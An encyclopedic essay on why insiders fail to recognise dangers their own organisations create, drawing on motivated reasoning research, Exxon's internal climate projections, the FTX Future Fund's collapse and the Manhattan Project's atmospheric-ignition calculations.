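# Why insiders may fail to recognise existential risk posed by their own organisation

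## What it means for insiders to recognise a danger their organisation creates

Many of the people who best understand a hazardous technology, such as a nuclear reactor, a spacecraft or an advanced AI system, work for the organisation that runs it. They see the test results, know which repairs are overdue, and can often say before anyone else how a failure would start. Insiders, meaning anyone who works for an organisation, runs it or depends on its funding, therefore tend to have the best information about the danger it creates. They also tend to have the strongest reasons not to conclude that the danger is serious, because their salaries, some of their friendships and much of their self-respect depend on the work.

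Researchers have studied this problem mostly through industrial accidents. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared public inquiries into three major disasters and found that the disasters shared several causes, including rigid institutional beliefs and neglect of complaints from outside. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) examines Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX and other cases. It argues that somebody knew of the hazard before such events, which people remember as freak accidents, but that social, political and economic pressures kept the organisation from acting on it. The same problem arises when an accident could end human civilisation, a danger that many AI researchers now see in their own field.

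### Risk to an organisation and risk from it

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims could recover. An existential risk is global and allows no recovery. Intelligent life that began on Earth would either die out or permanently lose most of its potential. A conventional world war falls outside the definition because humanity could eventually rebuild, though Bostrom adds that this does not make it acceptable. In the later *Existential Risk*, Bostrom specified that the extinction must be premature. Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction as such cannot be the catastrophe, because humanity will die out eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe. A catastrophe can also be existential without killing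 everyone, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, include a permanent dystopia. Catastrophic risk is the wider term and covers any risk of very large harm, including existential risk.

By Bostrom's definition, a risk exists whenever people have reason, given what they know at the time, to assign the bad outcome some probability. Before the first atomic test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk. By that standard, a good outcome does not show that the insiders who went ahead had judged the danger well.

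In business, "existential" can also describe a threat to a company's survival. The economist Tyler Cowen used both senses in *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund, a charitable fund that financed work on existential risk, had foreseen the existential risk to the fund itself, and that this gave grounds to doubt their predictions about humanity. Organisations handle the two kinds of danger differently. Owners, accountants and lawyers watch for threats to the organisation's survival because they stand to lose by them. No one inside has the same incentive to watch for threats to strangers. Such a threat may get attention only once someone has presented it as a threat to the firm. Kroll and colleagues describe this happening in technology companies, where research on harms goes through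 the legal and public relations departments and is recast as a question of reputation.

### Four steps from hazard to action

To recognise a danger their organisation creates, insiders must see the hazard, estimate its size, accept that their organisation adds to it, and act on that. People can fail at any of these steps, and Kroll and colleagues give examples of failure at each.

At Chernobyl, managers delayed a planned safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas, and the late shift did not see that the reactor had entered a hazardous state. With the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, people saw incidents but discounted them because they were too confident in the safety of the design. Early factory owners could not deny that their machines maimed people, but they and the machines' designers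 blamed the injuries on workers' misuse, and so never accepted their own part in causing them.

Silicon Valley Bank got as far as a measurement and then failed to act on it. Its risk department ran a stress test on the bank's bonds and found them vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model, and the bank went on taking more risk than it could bear. About two and a half years later it sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. (This was a risk to the bank more than from it, but the sequence would look much the same either way.)

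The bank also shows why it is ambiguous to say that an organisation "knew". Some of its employees had seen the hazard and estimated its size. But an organisation can be said to have completed a step only when the people with authority to change course base their decisions on the finding. A specialist's finding can fail to influence them in many ways. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described two in her work on the space shuttle: normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs because no disaster has followed, and structural secrecy, the loss of safety information through division of labour without anyone hiding it. "Acting" is also ambiguous, because for a junior engineer it may mean writing a memo or resigning, neither of which stops the project.

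### What distorts an insider's judgement

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes how people search their memory for beliefs that support the conclusion, build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and mistake the result for objectivity. For example, a student who wants to expect good marks may recall past successes more readily than failures. People come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", so strong evidence can still make them accept an unwelcome conclusion, but evidence about an accident that has never happened is seldom that strong.

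What triggers motivated reasoning is less clear. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller reviewed the later research in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025) and concluded that the best single predictor is how closely a question touches a person's identity. Money can matter too, though they leave open whether it does so on its own or only where it bears on self-image. If they are right, an engineer with a sense of mission may be more prone to it than a colleague who is there for the pay. They also consider it unsettled how researchers can distinguish motivated reasoning from other sources of bias. This is a problem for any study of insiders, because an engineer who has watched dozens of successful launches has reason to expect the next one to succeed, regardless of what the engineer wants to be true.

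Hubris is overconfidence in one's ability or virtue that leads to discounting warnings. In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025) reports the US Coast Guard's finding that Stockton Rush, who ran the submersible's owner, OceanGate, had ignored repeated warnings about the danger. Rush was one of the five, as Bahgat (2025) notes in *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable*. Few people would board a vessel they expected to collapse, so it is hard to explain the case by cynicism alone.

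Production pressure comes from schedules, money or rivals, and discourages caution. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that OceanGate was short of money and left the Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter, where temperature changes weakened the hull. Haste may also impair judgement directly. Several experiments that Kunda reviewed found that time pressure made people's biases worse. Others found that people who expected to justify their judgements to someone else showed less bias, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. If that carries over to organisations, a review should reduce bias more when staff know about it from the start than when they learn of it after making up their minds.

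People who think an organisation's work is too dangerous tend not to join, or they leave, so those who remain worry less. If ten engineers start a project and the three most anxious resign, a poll of the other seven will show more confidence than a poll of all ten would have, although nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect can also make an organisation more worried. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI developers can choose among employers and do move according to how serious a firm seems about safety, so a firm with a reputation for caution might attract worried people.

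People can make a forecast by reasoning from the details of the case (the inside view) or by checking how often similar cases went wrong (the outside view). For example, a team estimating when its bridge will open can add up the remaining tasks or look up how late the last twenty bridges were. Insiders know the most about the details, so they are tempted to rely on the inside view. In engineering, this often means multiplying together small failure probabilities for each part of a system. The result is reassuringly tiny, but it omits accidents caused by interactions between parts that each work as designed.

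### What Exxon's scientists projected and what the company said

These mechanisms explain how insiders might miss or underestimate a danger. The oil company Exxon is a useful check on them because its scientists saw the danger clearly. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) collects all 16 known projections of global temperature that scientists at Exxon, and later ExxonMobil, reported between 1977 and 2003 in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic co-authors.

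They then scored the projections against the temperatures that followed, in two ways. The simpler test compares predicted and observed warming per decade. It can be unfair to a model with sound physics and a wrong guess about future emissions, so the other test divides warming by the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, and scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

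implied response = 3.7 W/m² × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed the simpler test and 12 passed the other. Several projections were variants of one another, and when Supran and colleagues counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 passed the simpler test and 9 of 12 passed the other. Their headline range of 63 to 83% runs from the lowest of these four pass rates to the highest.

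They also calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast that the temperature would not change at all. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than "no change" scores below zero. The company's scientists did about as well as anyone:

| | ExxonMobil scientists (16 projections, 1977–2003) | Academic and government scientists (18 projections, 1970–2007) |
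| --- | --- | --- |
| Average predicted warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill, warming over time | 67% | 69% |
| Average skill, adjusted for forcing | 67% | 69% |
| Stated uncertainty | ±21% | ±16% |

The models that the company's own scientists helped produce scored slightly higher, at 72% and 75%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on warming over time. The only clearly inaccurate Exxon projection was the earliest, from 1977, which predicted too much warming.

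The knowledge also reached Exxon's management. An Exxon scientist briefed the corporation's management committee in 1977, and a 1982 briefing marked as proprietary, which included one of the better projections, circulated widely among managers. In a conference abstract of the same title, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) say that by the 1980s the company knew how much warming its products were likely to cause. This goes slightly further than the projections, which cover the whole world's emissions rather than Exxon's share, but an oil company is very unlikely to have missed the connection between its products and the warming.

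In public, however, the company cast doubt on the science. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty". In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that the models were too poor to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's own 1982 projection had put the difference at 1.3°C. The company's scientists had also calculated a limit on future emissions, which implied that some of its oil and gas might have to stay in the ground. The company's effect on the climate was therefore a risk to its own business as well as to others, but Supran and colleagues found no sign that it told investors about the limit.

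Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, though the scoring rests on published documents and standard methods. The documents show what the scientists reported and what managers received, but they cannot establish what Raymond or Tillerson privately believed. The evidence fits both deliberate deception and a chief executive who found reasons to distrust unwelcome graphs. Either way, the company's public statements were a very poor guide to what its scientists had found. An organisation that has not seen a danger can look identical from outside to one that has seen it and carried on, but better information would help only the first.

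### Why experience cannot correct an existential error

Most industries learn from accidents. Kroll and colleagues quote an aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Bostrom argues that people cannot learn about existential risks this way, because nobody would be left to learn from the error, and that institutions and instincts shaped by smaller disasters may work badly for larger ones.

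A clean record is weak evidence that an activity is safe. If an activity carries a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through 20 years unharmed is about 82% (0.99^20). If the annual risk were ten times smaller, the chance would be about 98%. Twenty years without a catastrophe are therefore only 1.2 times as likely under the smaller risk as under the larger, so an insider who cites them has offered hardly any evidence that the risk is low. The evidence is even weaker for extinction risk, because anyone alive to check the record will find it clean.

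Near misses reveal more about a danger than a count of actual catastrophes does. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo, and according to Hendrycks and colleagues, the captain and the political officer, whose consent a launch required, had both agreed to fire it. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it. No nuclear war followed, but the incident is still evidence of the danger because one man's presence made the difference. Smaller disasters can help too. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help estimate the chance of a large one, but adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

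Scholars disagree about how far lessons from ordinary disasters carry over. Kroll and colleagues think they apply very well to AI, and therefore reject talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction from the way harm arises in real organisations. Bostrom thinks existential risks are different in kind. These positions conflict less than they seem to. We can learn almost nothing from a reactor accident about how likely an AI system is to cause extinction, but we can learn something about how warnings travel through a hierarchy, and there is no obvious reason to expect engineers and managers to behave better when the stakes are higher.

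This evidence is biased because governments hold inquiries into disasters but seldom into ones that somebody prevented. A collection of famous accidents will therefore make insiders seem worse at recognising danger than they are, unless it also includes cases in which they recognised it and stopped.

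## The FTX Future Fund: existential-risk specialists who missed the collapse of their own funder

The Future Fund gave away money from a cryptocurrency fortune, and Cowen cited its end as a reason to doubt forecasts about humanity. It was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, an exchange where customers bought and sold cryptocurrency. Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and owned most of Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrency for its own profit. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the team said it planned to spend at least $100 million that year, and could in principle spend $1 billion, on AI safety, preventing biological catastrophes and other work to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead ran the fund, and its team included Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had co-founded effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most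 good with limited money and time.

Bankman-Fried supplied most of the foundation's money. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who held senior posts at Alameda or FTX, also gave large sums. The fund launched in February 2022 and received about 1,700 applications in its first open round. The EA Forum's page *Future Fund* puts its grants at around $100 million, though one estimate from within the movement was about $200 million, or half of all effective altruist funding in that period. Some grants went to organisations close to the fund's leaders. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million for Longview, which listed MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers.

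On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them because Alameda had used the money. The fund's team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior* quotes the team's "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" that had paid for their work. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues offered to answer grantees, but could do so only in a personal capacity. Some charities had already spent their grants and feared going into debt to pay them back.

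### Cowen's argument in steps

Cowen's post on Marginal Revolution that month is only a few sentences long. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People associated with the Future Fund were as close to it as anyone could be, and hardly any of them saw the threat to its existence.
2. The systems on which humanity's survival depends are far more complex than the fund, and far more distant.
3. These people's forecasts of existential risk therefore deserve less trust.
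4. Many real sources of existential risk come down to hubris and human frailty, so it is generally better to invest in talent and good institutions than to fine-tune forecasts.

*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous critique of effective altruism published in January 2023, quoted the post approvingly. About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, had written most of the critique before FTX collapsed. Many of the best replies to Cowen came from the debate it provoked on the movement's forum.

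### How close the insiders were

The fund's survival depended on FTX's finances, but there is no sign that its team ever saw FTX's accounts. Ellison, Wang and Singh did have access. All three pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried, whom a New York jury convicted in November 2023. Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had directed him to change FTX's code so that Alameda could withdraw more than it had deposited. The judge put customers' losses at $8 billion and sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. All four donors named in the fund's launch announcement had therefore taken part in the fraud. They had recognised the danger and carried on, much as Exxon's managers did, but the fund's specialists in catastrophic risk were too far removed from FTX's finances to see it.

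Some of FTX's problems were not hidden, however. John Ray, who had dealt with Enron after its collapse, became chief executive when FTX filed for bankruptcy and told the court he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. The group had no accounting department, supervisors approved payments by posting emojis in a chat, and Ray could not compile a full list of employees. He also described things no grantee could have discovered, including software that concealed the misuse of customers' money and Alameda's secret exemption from FTX's rules for automatically closing losing positions.

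A careful grantee who asked who sat on the board might have got a worrying answer. But asking for accounts might well have reassured them, because outside auditors had issued opinions on the 2021 accounts of FTX's main exchange. Ray later told the court not to rely on those accounts.

### Whether anyone else saw it

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the grantees in *Open Thread 250* (2022). Venture capitalists, billionaires and traders had trusted FTX. Investigative reporters, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission had missed the fraud, and FTX's rivals and critics had attacked it over other things. Alexander argued that anyone who could reliably tell which financial firms were worse than they looked could make billions, so it was unreasonable to expect that skill of an AI researcher with a $5,000 grant.

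This is a good defence of a small grantee, but less good for the people who ran the fund. By Alexander's own account, a leading investigative newsroom had taken $5 million from Bankman-Fried, and Democrats in Congress had taken $40 million, so these were hardly disinterested observers. The investors were not especially careful either. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that backed FTX, published an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried in which a colleague recalled him playing a computer game throughout the video call that won over its partners. If each investor took comfort from the others, their trust amounts to much less evidence than their number suggests. (Alexander had a stake as well, having helped the FTX Foundation find charities without pay, and admitted to having trusted and looked up to people at FTX and Alameda.)

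Alexander also observed in the same post that hundreds of other cryptocurrency projects had turned out to be fraudulent and gone bust. Anyone could have taken this outside view in February 2022. The fund's team could not have inferred from it that Bankman-Fried was stealing deposits, but they could have inferred that a promise of up to $1 billion from a three-year-old cryptocurrency company might well go unpaid, whether because of fraud, a fall in prices or a regulator's decision. They could then have asked for several years' money in advance, or warned grantees not to hire staff in the expectation of future payments.

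### Whether the miss tells us about other forecasts

Some participants in the forum debate answered Cowen with a parody that Alexander had written about press coverage of effective altruism. In it, a leading climatologist is wounded in a mass shooting, and a journalist asks why anyone should trust his projections for the year 2200 when he could not predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. The parody works because knowledge of the climate does not help anyone predict a shooting. One participant thought the comparison was too lenient on the fund, and proposed a climate organisation that builds its headquarters on a flood plain, buys no insurance and loses the building. That mistake would reduce confidence in the organisation's judgement because it is more closely related to its work.

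Another participant considered how close judging FTX was to the fund's own work by imagining a forecaster who warns of a new "pigeon flu". We would worry a great deal if the forecaster had been badly wrong about earlier pandemics, somewhat less if they had made elementary errors in a statistics paper, and hardly at all if they were bad at video games. The participant compared missing FTX to the statistics errors, which are embarrassing and suggest some lack of general competence but reveal little about the forecaster's skill with pandemics in particular. This comparison seems about right, because estimating the danger from a virus or an AI system takes technical knowledge that doesn't help in judging a donor, but both tasks require people to ask what could go wrong and to doubt convenient assumptions.

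Cowen's step from a nearby company to a distant and complex world assumes that nearer things are easier to predict, which is often untrue. Astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid millions of miles away more reliably than a charity can judge its donor's honesty. A donor can falsify accounts, and concealment made FTX harder to predict than its size would suggest. The asteroid comparison is less reassuring about dangers that companies create, because those companies can hide information too.

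Bayes' rule shows how much one missed forecast should change our opinion of a forecaster. To use illustrative numbers, suppose we give even odds that a forecaster is good at judging existential risk, and that good forecasters would miss a well-hidden fraud 90% of the time and poor ones 98% of the time. A miss multiplies the odds that the forecaster is good by 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92, so our confidence falls from 50% to about 48%. The change is small because good and poor forecasters alike would usually miss such a fraud.

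Cowen's claim was about a whole group, though. If 20 forecasters of the same quality had each looked into FTX independently and missed the fraud, we would multiply by 0.92 twenty times over. They did not do so, because they trusted the same people and heard the same stories, and the true figure lies somewhere in between. The result also changes if we ask about the easier question of whether the promised money might fail to arrive:

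| What the forecasters missed | Good forecasters miss it | Poor forecasters miss it | Odds multiplied by | Confidence falls from 50% to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hidden fraud, one forecaster | 90% | 98% | 0.92 | 48% |
| A hidden fraud, 20 independent forecasters | 90% each | 98% each | 0.18 | 15% |
| The chance that the money would not arrive, one forecaster | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 38% |

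How much trust the fund's leaders should lose therefore depends largely on whether they had thought about losing the money. One forum participant guessed that they had but underestimated the probability, which would justify only a modest loss of trust. Outsiders could not check this because the people involved were keeping quiet on legal advice.

Even a large loss of trust in these forecasters would not show that existential risk is low. In a later post about AI, Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical new technology, that existential risk is one distant possibility among many, and that society should go ahead. Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023) that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a huge alien ship approaching Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, and few people would be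 reassured by that. Alexander put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%. Anyone who distrusts that estimate should give it less weight and look for other evidence, which could lead to a higher or lower number.

### A question nobody had the job of asking

Several of Cowen's critics pointed out that nobody had made a forecast about FTX, so the fund's team had not made a bad one. A commenter in *How could we have avoided this*, another forum discussion, recalled that very few effective altruists had considered misconduct at FTX an important topic, so few ever estimated its probability. By contrast, people had debated existential risk from AI for years and made many explicit estimates of it.

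This distinction defends the forecasts that the specialists did make, but they may have overlooked other dangers entirely. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to allow for such dangers by putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen man-made causes at about 1 in 30 over the next century. The distinction also does not excuse the fund as an organisation. The first step in recognising a risk is to notice the hazard, and people who never ask about it have failed at that step, even if they would have judged it well.

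The most charitable reading of Cowen is that a movement with many people studying threats to humanity had almost nobody watching for threats to itself. A small episode from the launch fits this reading. University grants offices commented on the announcement to ask for the foundation's full name, address and charitable status. The University of California, Irvine, said that state law and its own policy required it to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity, and that it had been unable to do so. Readers voted down a similar request from another campus. The administrators noticed the gap in the funder's credentials because checking credentials was their job. The missing paperwork was not evidence of fraud, however, and had nothing to do with whether FTX could pay its customers.

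Someone in the same discussion objected that singling out FTX is hindsight bias, because a movement has many things with a 1% chance of failing and cannot take a competent person off other work to watch each one. That is a fair objection to hiring a full-time investigator of Bankman-Fried, but a weaker one to spending a few weeks looking into the source of roughly half the movement's money. The fund had run a public competition for project ideas, and as far as one participant knew, nobody suggested investigating its funder. Outsiders could have entered too, and Cowen's blog had shared the launch notice, *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022).

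### The warnings that did exist

Some people did raise concerns. *Doing EA Better* describes an entry to a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. The entry warned of the political and ethical risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires and named Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of damaging their career, and the entry won nothing. A related comment gave several reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried. Readers voted it down heavily, and its author eventually deleted it. *Doing EA Better* was itself published anonymously because its writers worried about losing funding.

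There were also more direct warnings. *Time* magazine reported in March 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried at Alameda had begun telling leaders of the movement in 2018 that he was dishonest and a careless manager, although none said they had expected fraud on this scale. The law firm Mintz later investigated for Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and found no evidence that anyone there had known of the crimes. The two accounts are compatible, since the leaders seem to have had evidence about Bankman-Fried's character but none about the missing deposits. They would still have had to infer from his untrustworthiness that their funding might disappear, and people who depended on the money had little reason to do so.

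### How much hubris explains

MacAskill later attributed the fraud mainly to Bankman-Fried's hubris and general attitude to risk, rather than to a mistaken calculation. Bankman-Fried had shown that attitude publicly in a 2022 interview, when Cowen asked whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it, and he was willing to. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so a person who cares only about expected value would never stop. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.1% (0.51^10). Few people who heard his answer seem to have asked whether he ran his company the same way.

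Alexander was reluctant to treat this as the main explanation, because so many cryptocurrency firms had failed through fraud that had nothing to do with philosophy. He expected ordinary vices to explain at least as much. But he thought a gambler who loses everything rarely accepts the loss calmly and is more likely to try unethical schemes to escape ruin.

Hubris is harder to show in the fund's team. Some forum critics saw it in a plan to shape humanity's long-term future from an organisation that lasted less than nine months, while others replied that only Bankman-Fried had shown hubris. The team depended on his money, and nobody was responsible for checking him. These two facts explain most of what the team failed to do, and would have had the same effect on modest people. This gives some support to Cowen's preference for institutions over finer forecasts, but the regulator, the auditors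 and the investors were also institutions, and they missed the problem too. CoinDesk's reporters exposed it after they obtained Alameda's balance sheet, which the fund's team could have asked Bankman-Fried to show them.

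## Physicists who calculated whether their own experiments could destroy the world

Nobody at the Future Fund had the job of checking whether its money was safe. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb did check whether it might destroy the world, three years before they tested it, and correctly concluded that it would not. Half a century later, physicists wrote safety reviews for two particle colliders before switching them on, and both machines have since run for years without harm. These insiders recognised possible hazards and tried to estimate them, but it is harder to say how far everyone else should have trusted them, because they belonged to the field that wanted the experiments.

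### Teller's question

In 1942 about eight physicists were working on the theory of the atomic bomb in Berkeley, California. The bomb would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Edward Teller hoped the heat of a fission explosion could also ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Teller also asked what that heat would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse, and if the first fusions heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

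Teller's calculation alarmed Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and he went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later headed the laboratory's theory division, worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and quickly convinced Teller. Oppenheimer agreed on his return. Bethe told this story in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

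Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed experiments to rule out a runaway reaction. Wiescher and Langanke explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe's reassurance depended on theory alone.

### Why the air does not burn

At Los Alamos, Teller passed the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski. The best-known account of their reasoning is a classified report, LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. That was a year after the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, so the report may differ in detail from what they had worked out beforehand. Its argument compares two rates:

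1. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses.
2. To estimate production, the three physicists took the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). This releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and they assumed that every fusion released that much. They also assumed that any two nuclei energetic enough to touch would fuse.
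3. To estimate losses, they calculated how fast hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which then give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.
4. They divided losses by production and called the result the safety factor. As long as it exceeds one, the reaction dies out.

The factor stayed above one at every temperature, but it shrank as the air got hotter. At around 100 billion degrees it fell to about 1.6, which the three physicists found disquieting.

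However, no bomb could produce such a temperature in enough air. Alpha particles would carry their energy out of a small fireball, so the bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. That would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, even if all the energy heated the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought that at most about 1% of the energy would do so, which raises the requirement above 100,000 tonnes. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air around real explosions at a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times too low.

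LA-602 still could not rule out some more complicated way for the air to burn, and it called for further work because of "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". According to Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, work on a machine to collide nitrogen nuclei began in the spring of 1951, almost six years after Trinity. The measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made them, recalled that for security reasons nobody told the experimenters directly why anyone wanted the data.

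The 1946 analysis also left out a reaction that did happen. Neutrons from the explosions turned atmospheric nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and bomb tests had doubled its share of the carbon in the air by the 1960s. The reaction posed no danger of ignition, but its omission shows that even a careful list of nuclear reactions can be incomplete.

### Compton's three in a million

The public learned of the worry mainly from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the key passage. Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck added that the calculated figure was slightly lower, and so the work continued. (Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, which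 is nine times smaller.)

There are good reasons to doubt the passage. Nautilus notes that many of Compton's quotations in the article repeat his own 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood him. In 1976, after another physicist had repeated the figure, Bethe wrote: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." LA-602 gives only a ratio of energies, and there is no obvious way to convert that into a probability of ignition.

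Someone may have calculated a probability, though. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1998 article that shortly before the test a physicist had asked him to check the arithmetic for the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic correct but questioned the physical formulas behind it, since nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The physicist replied that he wanted Hamming to check only the arithmetic.

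If Compton did set such a threshold, it was a strange one. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Some people would accept that risk to end a war that was killing millions. But Compton also told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to "run the chance of drawing the final curtain on mankind", and someone who meant that literally would not have accepted a three-in-a-million chance.

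### Who checked the work and who was never asked

Everyone known to have checked the calculation worked for the project. Wartime secrecy made an outside review almost impossible and kept information from some insiders too. Bethe said that Compton kept worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. At the Trinity test, the light and heat lasted long enough that James Conant, one of the project's most senior administrators, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Bethe was certain that it would not, and his fear that morning was that the bomb would fizzle.

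There is no record that the scientists told President Roosevelt or President Truman about the possibility, but Adolf Hitler certainly heard of a similar one. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit and received no clear answer. Inside Science quotes Speer's recollection that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of the earth becoming a glowing star.

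The insiders' confidence varied over time. In October 1945 Teller assured the physicist Enrico Fermi that even a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He called it impossible three decades later, after the Oak Ridge measurements had strengthened the case against ignition.

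Percy Bridgman raised the matter again in 1946, before the US Navy exploded a bomb under water. He was a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures and admitted to knowing little nuclear physics. He wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe appeared "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He also feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that physicists had been casual about the danger. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything.

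The blog post *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* presents the episode as a model of care because physicists in a wartime race stopped to prove that their weapon would not ignite the atmosphere. This seems right to me about the physics, and Teller deserves particular credit.

 

Edward Teller wanted to build a fusion weapon, so motivated reasoning should have steered him away from a question that might have ended the project. Raising it deserves more praise than the decision about how much remaining doubt was tolerable, which a handful of physicists made for everyone alive.

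### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, the same laboratory made a serious mistake about which nuclei would react. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

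The error concerned lithium, which the bomb contained in two forms. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the nucleus splits and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this, but assumed the more common lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. In the explosion, fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, and the extra tritium, which Warrior Maven's *The Lithium Blues, or How America Triggered an Out-of-Control Nuke* calls a "tritium bonus", more than doubled the yield.

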